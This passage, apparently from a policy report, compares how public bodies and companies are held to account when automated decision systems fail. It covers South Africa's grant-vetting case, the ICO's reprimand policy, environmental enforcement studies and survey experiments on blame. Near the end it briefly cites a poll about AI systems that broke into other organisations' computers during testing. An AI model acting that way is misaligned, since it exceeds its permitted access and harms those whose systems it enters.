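| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
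| Other | 5 |
| A company withdrew the system | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because most decisions had more than one cause. On average, the researchers recorded 2.4 factors per system.

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, which suggests that public bodies often abandon software for much the same reason companies do, because it doesn't work. Outside pressure was also common once a system was in use. Of the 31 cancellations at that stage, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge. Only three of the 61 systems were cancelled partly because a company withdrew its product, the closest equivalent to a recall in the study.

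The press probably had less influence than the figures suggest, because the researchers used news reports to find cases. They would have had trouble finding a system that an agency quietly dropped after an internal test. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 federal inventory, or roughly 325, had ended. That is more than five times the number of cases Redden and colleagues found across all the countries they studied, though many of those federal uses were probably minor.

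The study also cannot show how well any kind of pressure works, because it includes only systems that public bodies paused or cancelled. If 19 systems ended after legal action, another 19 or 100 might have stayed in use despite it. Until 2019, Robodebt would have counted among the systems that stayed in use.

### A court ruling against automated vetting in South Africa

South Africa has so far kept its system for vetting grant applicants despite a court defeat. Since 2020, the government has paid a monthly grant, now 370 rand (about $23), to working-age adults with almost no income. Software checks applicants' bank accounts every month and searches government databases for signs of other income. Under the bank check, anyone who received more than 624 rand that month does not qualify.

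Suppose an unemployed woman's brother sends her 700 rand to buy school shoes for his daughter. The bank check counts the money as her income, so she loses that month's grant.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the system, and the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) found that the fully automated bank check did not account for why people had received money. Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable, partly because people stayed on them after their circumstances changed. Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred new evidence, so the woman in the example could not have shown what the 700 rand was for.

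The judge declared the rules behind both checks unconstitutional. He also concluded that the state had kept using the bank check, which wrongly refused some people, to reduce the number it had to pay.

It is unclear how many people the software has wrongly excluded. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the campaigners' figures of a 33% error rate for the database checks and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. The rejection rate does not show that the original decisions were right, because appellants could not submit new evidence.

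Between March and April 2022, the number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), blames the new digital application process for a drastic fall in successful applications. But the government also lowered the income limit to 350 rand that April, so the automation probably caused only part of the fall.

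The High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, allAfrica reported. Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends the original order, and the monthly checks were still running when the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers admitted outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said applicants could appeal and have their information corrected. The lawyers also argued that there were about 15 million people on the system and that processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis".

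The appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The finance ministry has insisted that the government wait for the judgment before moving ahead with a policy to replace the grant.

If the High Court's order survives the appeal, it would stop the checks, but it would not reverse past refusals or require the state to pay people whom the software wrongly refused. Someone wrongly excluded for two years would have lost 8,880 rand at the current rate.

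### What private users have to publish

A private lender could run the same bank check without telling the public. In Europe, data protection law requires companies and public bodies to tell people about significant decisions made entirely by software, but this information goes to the individual, not into a public record. The EU AI Act requires only public bodies and those acting for them to register their use of high-risk systems. Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks to their business, but for a large bank, wrongly rejecting a few thousand customers may not count as a serious risk.

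New York City has gone further for hiring. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates must have them audited for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. California's register has the same weakness, but the state's technology department can question agencies about their answers.

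No rule like M-25-21 requires American companies to stop using decision software that lacks safeguards. An insurer might still retire a faulty model quickly for commercial reasons, but the public would probably not find out. A federal agency that retired the same model should list it as retired.

### Counting incidents from press reports

Incident databases cover both sectors, but they depend heavily on journalists. Volunteers submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group them into incidents. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. A failure that no journalist covers is unlikely to appear in either.

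The totals are also hard to interpret because incidents differ in size. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people but is a single incident in the AI Incident Database, so a chatbot that gives one customer an embarrassing answer can count as much. COMPAS, by contrast, has at least two entries.

Press coverage does not consistently favour one sector. Failures in consumer products from famous companies may be easier to find than most public-sector failures, because these products attract attention and anyone can test a chatbot and publish the result. With software that makes decisions about people, public-sector failures are probably easier to find, because agencies have to disclose more than companies do.

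A simple count of known failures could be misleading. Suppose, hypothetically, that public bodies and companies each run 1,000 decision systems. Fifty of the public systems fail, and journalists discover 60% of these failures. A hundred of the private systems fail, but journalists discover only 10%. The count would include 30 public failures and 10 private ones, even though the private systems failed twice as often.

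| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 50 | 100 |
| Share discovered | 60% | 10% |
| Failures in the database | 30 | 10 |

A database could contain three times as many public failures as private ones even if private systems failed twice as often, provided public failures were much more likely to be discovered. Nobody knows the discovery rates, so a higher count for either sector does not show that its systems fail more often. Counts over time have the same problem, because if governments started reporting every failure, their record would look worse at first even if their systems had not changed.

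## How regulators treat public and private owners under the same rules

Environmental law allows a fairer comparison of the public and private sectors than counts of AI incidents do. American governments and companies both run power plants, hospitals and waterworks under the same federal standards, and regulators record who violates them. Research on these violations does not concern AI, but it shows how regulators act when the violator is publicly owned.

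### A model of compliance and enforcement

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro start from the usual assumption that an organisation obeys a rule if obeying is less of a burden than breaking it. They argue that both burdens differ for public bodies.

Public bodies have more trouble paying for compliance than companies do. New equipment costs the same for both, but a company can usually pass the expense on to its customers. The manager of a city waterworks has to persuade elected officials to raise water rates or find the money elsewhere, and they may refuse.

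A public body has less to lose than a company from breaking the same rule. A company caught polluting may lose customers and see its share price fall, which sometimes does more damage than the fine. A public body has fewer competitors and a better chance of escaping the rule through the courts or the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of legal battles over its Tellico Dam but later won an exemption through legislation.

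The regulator also weighs the difficulty of imposing a penalty, which is greater for a public body even though a violation does the same damage whoever commits it. The regulator may depend on the agency's services or regard its managers as fellow public servants, and the penalty is more likely to be overturned on appeal. The regulator also cannot threaten to close the agency. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly put the US Navy out of business. They therefore expected public owners to break the rules more often and receive severe penalties less often.

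### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. Each utility served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

The analysis adjusted for the state, the year, the facility's size and past violations, and the surrounding county's poverty, income, unemployment and ethnic make-up. It also adjusted for earlier inspections of power plants and hospitals, and for the age of water systems and whether their water came from underground.

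| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Absolute difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the Clean Air Act in a given year | 9% more likely | 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority violator" of that act | 20% more likely | 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | 0.02 a year | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | 0.18 a year | Yes |
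| Any sanction for breaking the Clean Air Act | 1% less likely | Under 1 percentage point | No |
| A fine for breaking the Clean Air Act | 20% less likely | 5 percentage points | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3% less likely | 3 percentage points | No |

(The 3% in the last row matches the absolute difference, so the relative difference is probably larger.)

Some of these gaps are smaller than the relative figures suggest. In a typical year, about 50 of every 1,000 private power plants and hospitals might be high-priority violators, compared with about 60 of every 1,000 similar public ones. The gap in fines matters more. The figures imply that if 25 of every 100 enforcement actions against private violators included a fine, about 20 of every 100 against public violators would.

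The evidence of leniency depends mainly on that one result. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result also counts, because their data cover almost every large utility rather than a sample. But chance affects which utilities break a rule in a given four years, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time even if regulators treated both kinds of owner alike. When they extended the Clean Air Act analysis of violations to all facilities, public owners still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

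The study also did not measure costs or motives. Public hospitals may break more rules because they treat more patients who cannot pay and have less money for maintenance. Regulators may fine them less often because their violations are milder in ways the records don't show. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* reports that Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can bring its own loss of accountability.

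### The disagreement over drinking water

By contrast, an earlier study of drinking water, *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008), found that ownership generally made little difference to whether utilities obeyed the law.

The two studies covered very different utilities. Wallsten and Kosec included every community water system in the country from 1997 to 2003. Nearly 22,000 of the private systems served 500 people or fewer, and many appeared to be mobile home parks, apartment complexes and resorts. Konisky and Teodoro left out systems that served fewer than 10,000 people, which excluded about 98% of private ones.

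Wallsten and Kosec found that, among smaller systems, private owners exceeded contaminant limits less often than public owners but failed to test or report more often. The pattern reversed among larger systems, especially those serving more than 100,000 people.

Konisky and Teodoro describe Wallsten and Kosec's results as broadly consistent with their own once differences in method are taken into account. The two studies agree on monitoring at large utilities, where public owners did worse in both. They agree less on health violations, because Wallsten and Kosec found more contaminant violations at large private utilities. This may be partly because Konisky and Teodoro also counted failures to treat water properly. Wallsten and Kosec left these out of their main analysis because there were too few, but in their raw averages, local government systems had twice as many as private ones.

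Wallsten and Kosec found a more consistent effect from what they call benchmark competition. Utilities broke fewer rules in counties where several systems shared the customers, perhaps because residents and regulators could compare a bad utility with its neighbours. A national benefits agency has no neighbours to compare it with, but people could compare councils or hospitals if these had to publish their error rates.

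A larger study, *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), used records of more than 317,000 water systems from 1988 to 2017. Public systems had more health violations but fewer monitoring violations than private ones, and this also held among community systems alone. The monitoring result contradicts Konisky and Teodoro, but it may not apply to large utilities because most of the systems were again small and private.

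The 2020 study suggests that some private owners skip tests to avoid finding contamination. A utility that exceeds a contaminant limit may have to replace pipes, while one that misses a test may only have to send in the sample. States issued administrative orders for 8.8% of contaminant violations but only 4% of monitoring violations. Notes in the records show that many private systems never submitted the missing samples. If those samples would have revealed contamination, the records understate contamination in private systems. The study has no independent measurements of the water, so it cannot confirm this.

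A national study that Allaire, Wu and Lall published in 2018 also associated private ownership with higher compliance, according to Water Finance & Management's *New data suggests regulated water companies deliver higher quality water*. An expanded analysis reached a similar conclusion, but the private water industry's trade association paid for it.

All these water studies rely on an EPA database. GAO found that some of its ownership entries are inaccurate and that the EPA does not verify them. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference between owners, but errors concentrated in certain states or kinds of utility could create a false one.

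There is fair evidence that public water systems have more recorded health violations than private ones, but the result for monitoring depends on system size. None of the other water studies compared penalties for public and private owners. The best support for the finding of leniency toward public owners is a 1999 study, cited by Konisky and Teodoro, in which courts imposed lower civil penalties on government-owned violators.

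### Reprimands instead of fines in Britain

Britain has an official policy of leniency towards public bodies in data protection. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which covers many automated decisions about people. It can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Parliament chose to let the ICO fine public bodies too.

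In June 2022, the UK Information Commissioner, John Edwards, began a two-year trial of fining public bodies only in the most serious cases. In other cases, his office (the ICO) would use warnings, orders to change a practice, and reprimands. A reprimand is a formal finding that an organisation broke the law. The ICO now publishes reprimands, but they have no direct financial cost for the organisation.

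Edwards doubted that large fines deterred public bodies as well as they deterred companies, according to Civil Service World's *Information Commissioner's Office reviews public sector approach*. He also objected that the fines would hurt the people those bodies serve. A hospital fined £500,000 for leaking patients' records has £500,000 less to spend on treating people, including those same patients. In ITPro's *ICO*, he used this argument to answer the charge that he was treating the public sector more leniently.

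The argument that fines harm public services is weaker for some public bodies than for others. According to the ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024), the Department for Work and Pensions, which must pay benefits by law, said that a fine would not have directly affected its frontline services. Fines on central government departments return to the Treasury, much as they did in the Netherlands, whereas fines on public bodies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland take money from those nations. For a national benefits agency, the better objection to a fine is that it may achieve nothing, as may fines on public bodies under the EU AI Act.

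During the trial, the ICO issued about 60 reprimands to public bodies, up from 39 in the previous two years. It puts the fines at £1.2 million, compared with a possible £23.2 million without the policy. Some of the largest reductions were in these cases:

| Public body | Failure | Possible fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | A third party used a database of learning records for commercial purposes | £10.03 million | Reprimand |
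| Police Service of Northern Ireland | Released personal details of its workforce in a spreadsheet | £5.6 million | £750,000 fine |
| Hackney Council | Attackers got into 440,000 files | £1.35 million | Reprimand |
| Tavistock and Portman NHS trust | Revealed sensitive data through an email error | £784,800 | £78,400 fine |
| Ministry of Defence | Revealed email addresses of people eligible for its Afghan relocation scheme | £700,000 | £350,000 fine |

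The £23.2 million is an upper estimate because the organisations could have argued for lower fines. The education department alone accounts for 43% of it. The totals include three cases that the ICO decided after the trial ended in June 2024, among them the police fine. Without those cases, public bodies paid about £480,000 out of a possible £15.3 million. With or without them, public bodies paid no more than about 5% of what they might have owed.

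### What the review could measure

The ICO's own economists reviewed the trial, though they had not helped design or run it. They surveyed data protection officers, the staff who oversee an organisation's compliance, and used workshops, interviews and enforcement records. The final survey of central government had only 22 respondents. There was no control group and little baseline data, and the respondents had a professional interest in how seriously their employers took the ICO.

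Of the 22 officers, 10 said their departments had introduced or improved procedures because of the policy. Many considered published reprimands an effective deterrent because senior managers feared the embarrassment. Officers elsewhere in the public sector were more critical. Several said the reduced threat of a fine made it harder to get resources or keep colleagues interested in compliance. One had avoided publicising the policy because staff who thought they could be fined were more careful.

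The difference may come from how the ICO ran the trial. It reduced fines across the public sector but concentrated its extra meetings and advice on central government. Figures in the ICO's *Post-implementation review annexes* (2024) fit this explanation. In the second year, central departments reported 9% fewer data breaches than in the year before the trial, while the public sector as a whole reported 25% more. But the central government figures are small, at about 200 reports a year, and organisations may report more breaches because they have become better at noticing them.

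Critics have relied too heavily on these figures. In November 2025, more than 70 campaign groups, academics and lawyers asked a parliamentary committee to support an investigation into the ICO. They blamed weak enforcement for an 11% rise in reported breaches and an 8% rise in complaints (Smalley, 2025, *UK privacy regulator has seen 'collapse in enforcement activity,' rights coalition says*). The ICO annexes contain the same percentages, which compare quarterly averages before and during the trial, but the rise in complaints was not statistically significant. The review also did not compare public bodies with companies over the same period, so it cannot show whether the policy caused either rise.

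### The critics and the November 2025 update

The campaign group Open Rights Group published a more detailed criticism, the *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (Ohrvik-Stott, Killock and delli Santi, 2024). It argued that reprimands cannot be deterring public bodies if some of those bodies keep breaking the law. It called on the ICO to use all its powers unless it could prove that another approach worked substantially better, and on Parliament to ban second reprimands.

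The Ministry of Defence, one of those cited as repeat offenders, is a weaker example than it looks. Its Afghan email breach happened in 2021, before the trial began, so the breach cannot show that the new policy failed to deter. The ministry also told the ICO reviewers that a reprimand over its backlog of requests for personal data had helped it get the resources to deal with them.

Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues also addressed the problem of punishing victims twice. They suggested that Parliament could spend some of the income from fines on better data protection in the public sector, or on compensating people whose data had leaked. A fined hospital would still have less money for treatment, but the victims could receive part of the fine.

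A month later, Edwards announced in *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024) that the policy would continue. He did not mention the group, but he cited changes that organisations had made after reprimands and promised clearer rules on when he would impose a fine. In the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), he added that he could put pressure on public bodies through senior officials or Parliament, and that this often achieved more than a fine. Companies are less exposed to such pressure, which is a reasonable argument for treating the sectors differently if the regulator actually uses that pressure.

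The clearer rules appeared in November 2025 as ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025). A public body may face a fine if its breach is "egregious", and the policy lists factors that could make it so:

- actual or potential harm to people, including discrimination or bias from automated decisions
- intent or a high degree of negligence
- relevant earlier breaches, especially on a similar subject

The last factor partly addresses the complaint about repeat offenders, but the ICO can still issue a second reprimand. Even for an egregious breach, it can reduce the fine because the offender is a public body.

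The ICO has also rarely fined companies recently. It issued four data protection fines to private organisations in 2023–24, as Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues note. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, Erdos (2025) counts two fines under the main data protection law the following year, one of which must have been the police fine. Germany and Spain each imposed more than 200. Erdos also reports that reprimands fell from 31 to nine. A British bank with a faulty lending model might therefore escape a fine almost as easily as a benefits agency, despite the official difference in policy.

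### Applying these findings to AI

The incentives that make regulators lenient with public owners probably apply to AI too. A regulator that orders a benefits agency to turn off its software risks delaying payments to people who need them. The agency may also need ministers to approve the money for better testing, while a private insurer can raise its premiums to fund it.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI. Drinking water has numerical limits for contaminants and a legal timetable for tests, so inspectors can usually tell when a utility has broken a rule. Few AI systems have comparable limits or required tests. An agency or company that never checks whether its model wrongly accuses people has no error rate to report, and the 2020 water study suggests that organizations can be tempted not to check. A comparison of recorded AI violations might therefore mostly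 reflect which sector tests more.

The American study also has little data on national government bodies, which matter most here. Local governments owned 84% of the water utilities that Konisky and Teodoro examined, and the federal government owned only 73. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved national agencies, whose regulators belonged to the same government. That could make a regulator more reluctant to act, but the study's results on penalties were mixed across levels of government, so they don't show how much more.

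The British policy is more relevant to AI because the ICO could well be the regulator that investigates a biased public model. The ICO says the policy reduced or replaced a fine in 12 cases, but none of them involved automated decisions about people, so its promise to take such bias seriously remains largely untested. Not all regulators are lenient, as the Dutch fines on the tax office show. According to the ICO review, 37% of data protection authorities in the European Economic Area do not fine public bodies, 33% reduce their fines, and 27% apply the same rules to everyone.

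## Survey experiments on blame

Britain's Information Commissioner thinks that pressure through Parliament and senior officials often achieves more than fining a public body. That pressure depends on the public, because ministers have little to fear when an agency's system fails if people blame the software or the company that wrote it.

Researchers study blame with survey experiments. They write a short story about a failure, change one detail, such as whether a person or a program made the decision, and give each respondent one version at random. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail caused the difference.

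### Human and algorithmic discrimination

Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by public bodies. The discrimination was by a human in some versions of the survey and by an algorithm in others. Respondents held the public body no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated. The sample was probably large enough to reveal a moderate or large difference. The researchers also registered their plan in advance, so they could not pick the comparison that gave the best result.

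The answers probably come from a panel survey that Busuioc and Weißmüller (2025) describe in *On accountability of public agencies (automated vs non-automated decision-making)*. Of the 3,049 adults invited, one chosen at random from each household, 82% responded. That is a much better sample than the paid online volunteers in many such experiments. But the survey took place in spring 2023, two years after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Many respondents would already have connected discriminatory software with the government, so people elsewhere might excuse an agency more readily.

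Experiments on hiring had the opposite result. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies of gender discrimination by employers. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible, because they were less likely to think an algorithm was prejudiced.

The Dutch and hiring studies used different stories and samples, and either could explain why their results differ. The two studies therefore don't establish that an algorithm protects a company from blame but not a public body.

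### Algorithms from outside suppliers

Alon-Barkat and colleagues did find that respondents blamed the public body less for a discriminatory algorithm from an outside developer than for one it had built itself. The researchers warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. This would matter in the United States, where contractors helped develop most of the federal systems whose developers are known.

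An agency that buys its software may be blamed less, and so face less political pressure, without its supplier facing much more legal pressure. Voters cannot remove a supplier, and suing one is difficult. Victims of MiDAS, for example, won far less in total from its suppliers than from the state.

The experiment told respondents where the algorithm came from, which people often don't know in real cases. Outsourcing also doesn't always prevent blame, since the Post Office still faced a public outcry over Horizon, which Fujitsu had supplied. Companies may benefit from outsourcing as much as public bodies do. Nobody has shown that a bank gets more blame for software it wrote than for software it bought, so the Dutch result does not yet show a difference between the state and private firms.

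### Judges who follow or reject an algorithm

Some legal scholars fear that officials will defer too much to algorithms, because they can blame the algorithm if they follow a bad recommendation but have no excuse if they overrule a good one. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. In their scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. The judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. An advised judge either follows a recommendation to grant probation or rejects one to imprison the driver.

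The first experiment combined two American samples, 2,765 people in all, who rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. Compared with deciding alone, following the algorithm's advice raised the judge's average rating by about 0.8 points, and rejecting it raised the rating by about 0.5. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less.

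In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, the differences went in the same direction but were small enough to be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that using the algorithm did not shield the judge from blame; whether it increased blame is unclear. Respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement assigned more blame, and one explained that judges "hold the office".

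Respondents might find it much harder to decide whom to blame for a scheme like Robodebt than for a judge's decision. Responsibility for Robodebt was spread across two departments, whereas a judge is one identifiable person who makes one visible decision.

Officials may also expect more protection from blame than the public would give them. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the decision. If so, judges may rely on the algorithm too much even though voters would not excuse them.

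### Blame that moves to the victim

A court cannot hold software liable, so jurors who blame it must assign the blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one case, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

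In between 27% and 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the person using the AI instead of the company. The range is wide because the result depends on how the researchers calculate the shift. The result also rests on a small number of people.

Even a small shift in blame can be expensive for a victim. If a victim with a $100,000 loss is 1% at fault, the usual American approach reduces the compensation by $1,000, but under a stricter rule called contributory negligence, the victim gets nothing.

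None of the cases involved a public body, but a juror who at first blamed MiDAS might similarly come to blame claimants who had missed its questionnaires. This risk is greater in claims against companies than in claims against the US federal government, because judges decide claims under the Federal Tort Claims Act without a jury.

### From one failed system to others

People also judge other agencies by one agency's failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In a typical experiment, people read that either an algorithm or a person had made serious errors for one American state. They then rated how likely another algorithm or person, working for a different state, was to make errors, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Some of the stories came from real news articles, including ones about MiDAS and the cuts to Tammy Dobbs's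 home care in Arkansas.

| Experiment | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, based on the Arkansas case | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Unemployment fraud, based on MiDAS, with technology specialists | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 403, split between this version and the next | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, but with a note that different states' algorithms have little in common | | 4.64 | 4.45 |

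Participants expected another algorithm to fail more than they expected another person to. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all much alike, and the gap nearly disappeared when they told participants that algorithms differ. It also disappeared in a separate experiment when the second state's algorithm only assisted a human who made the final decision. A government could therefore reassure people by promising human oversight, even if its staff lacked the time or authority to overrule the software.

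This tendency could weaken the incentive to be careful. If every agency loses trust when one agency's software fails, the careless agency bears only part of the damage and careful agencies share the rest. But distrusting the other agencies is sometimes reasonable, because several agencies may buy the same product.

The human versions of these stories are also rather artificial. No state employs one person to calculate everybody's benefits, so participants may have imagined a much smaller failure when they read about a person.

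In an experiment with 201 parents and expectant parents, reading about an algorithm's failure elsewhere also made people more reluctant to apply for family assistance than reading about a person's failure did (an average of 3.97 out of 7, compared with 2.93). Not applying is a form of exit, but a benefits agency loses nothing when people do it.

### Trust and the sense of control

People's views of government can change before anything fails. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) recruited 1,201 people in Britain, who each read three descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Officials did the work in some versions, and AI did it in others. Every AI version described advantages such as greater efficiency, and some added a drawback: that the system was hard to understand, that its decisions were hard to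 challenge, or that the government could no longer manage without it.

When respondents read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also felt they had less control over government decisions. Mentioning any drawback reduced trust below its level in the human version. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and about two-thirds of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

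The human version did not mention matching drawbacks, although an official's decision can be just as hard to understand or challenge. Some of the fall in trust may therefore be a reaction to bad news of any kind. The experiment also did not measure blame. Still, it suggests ministers have a political reason not to tell people how hard a system's decisions are to challenge.

### The missing comparison

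No published experiment appears to have tested the central comparison between state-funded and private deployment by describing the same failure to everyone and varying only whether a government or a company ran the system.

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study of 5,000 Americans, comes closest to comparing state-funded and private deployment. Each participant read two stories, one about an organisation that rejected a well-qualified job applicant and one about a state agency that wrongly denied unemployment benefits on suspicion of fraud. Either an algorithm or people made the decision.

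| Share who called the process unfair | Algorithm decided | People decided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 65% | 23% | 42 points |
| Unemployment benefits | 70% | 42% | 28 points |

The smaller difference for benefits does not mean that Americans are more forgiving of a state's algorithm. In the benefits story, the agency had clearly made a mistake, so more people objected even when officials rather than an algorithm had decided. In the job story, the employer might have had a good reason to choose someone else. Participants also always read the job story first, and those who had just read about a hiring algorithm judged the benefits algorithm more harshly. Finally, participants weren't told that the employer was a private company.

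Respondents were slightly more willing to take legal action over an algorithm's decision than over a human's. This is mildly encouraging for accountability in both sectors, although respondents could say they would sue without having to pay for a lawsuit.

Other studies come close to comparing blame for state and private AI failures. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI used AI, but both are public bodies, and the survey measured trust and support instead of blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment that asked how much people blamed the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, but did not vary who ran the system. In a YouGov poll about AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers during testing, 56% of Britons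 held the company that built and deployed the AI most responsible, and 8% chose government or regulators. The poll did not ask about a system that a government had built.

The missing experiment, a direct comparison of blame for a public body and a company, would not be difficult to run. Half the respondents could read that a tax authority's fraud software had wrongly flagged a thousand honest people, and the other half that an insurer's had. By a standard calculation, about 800 respondents would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect about as small as those in the first experiment on judges. Testing whether outsourcing protects a public body more than a company would take about 3,100, because it requires comparing outsourcing's effect on blame for one with its effect on blame for the other.

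### Votes, resignations and budgets

Even a perfect experiment on blame would not show whether anyone loses power. Ozer and colleagues also asked respondents how likely they were to vote for the judge. The judge's use of advice made no difference to their answers, even in the first experiment, where it had raised blame. Real voters also consider parties, taxes and other issues, and they may never hear about the failure. Survey respondents are told that software failed and who was using it, facts that journalists and lawyers took years to establish in some real cases.

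Victims alone are also usually too few to change an election. Even MiDAS wrongly accused only about 0.4% of Michigan's population. Politicians have more to fear if many people who were not harmed care enough to vote differently, but an average blame rating does not measure how many do.

Resignations depend on party leaders, coalition partners and timing. The Dutch cabinet, for example, stepped down with an election approaching. Respondents who blame "the public body" have also not said whether the minister, the agency head or the system's designer should lose their job.

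Blame could lead legislators to cut an agency's funding as punishment or increase it to pay for better testing. The earlier illustration of an agency head's incentives expressed political damage as a sum of money, but no survey can convert points on a blame scale into money. Blame may affect suppliers' finances sooner. Ozer and colleagues note that several American jurisdictions dropped or declined contracts for tools such as COMPAS and the policing program PredPol as public scrutiny increased, though doubts about the tools' accuracy may have mattered as much as blame.
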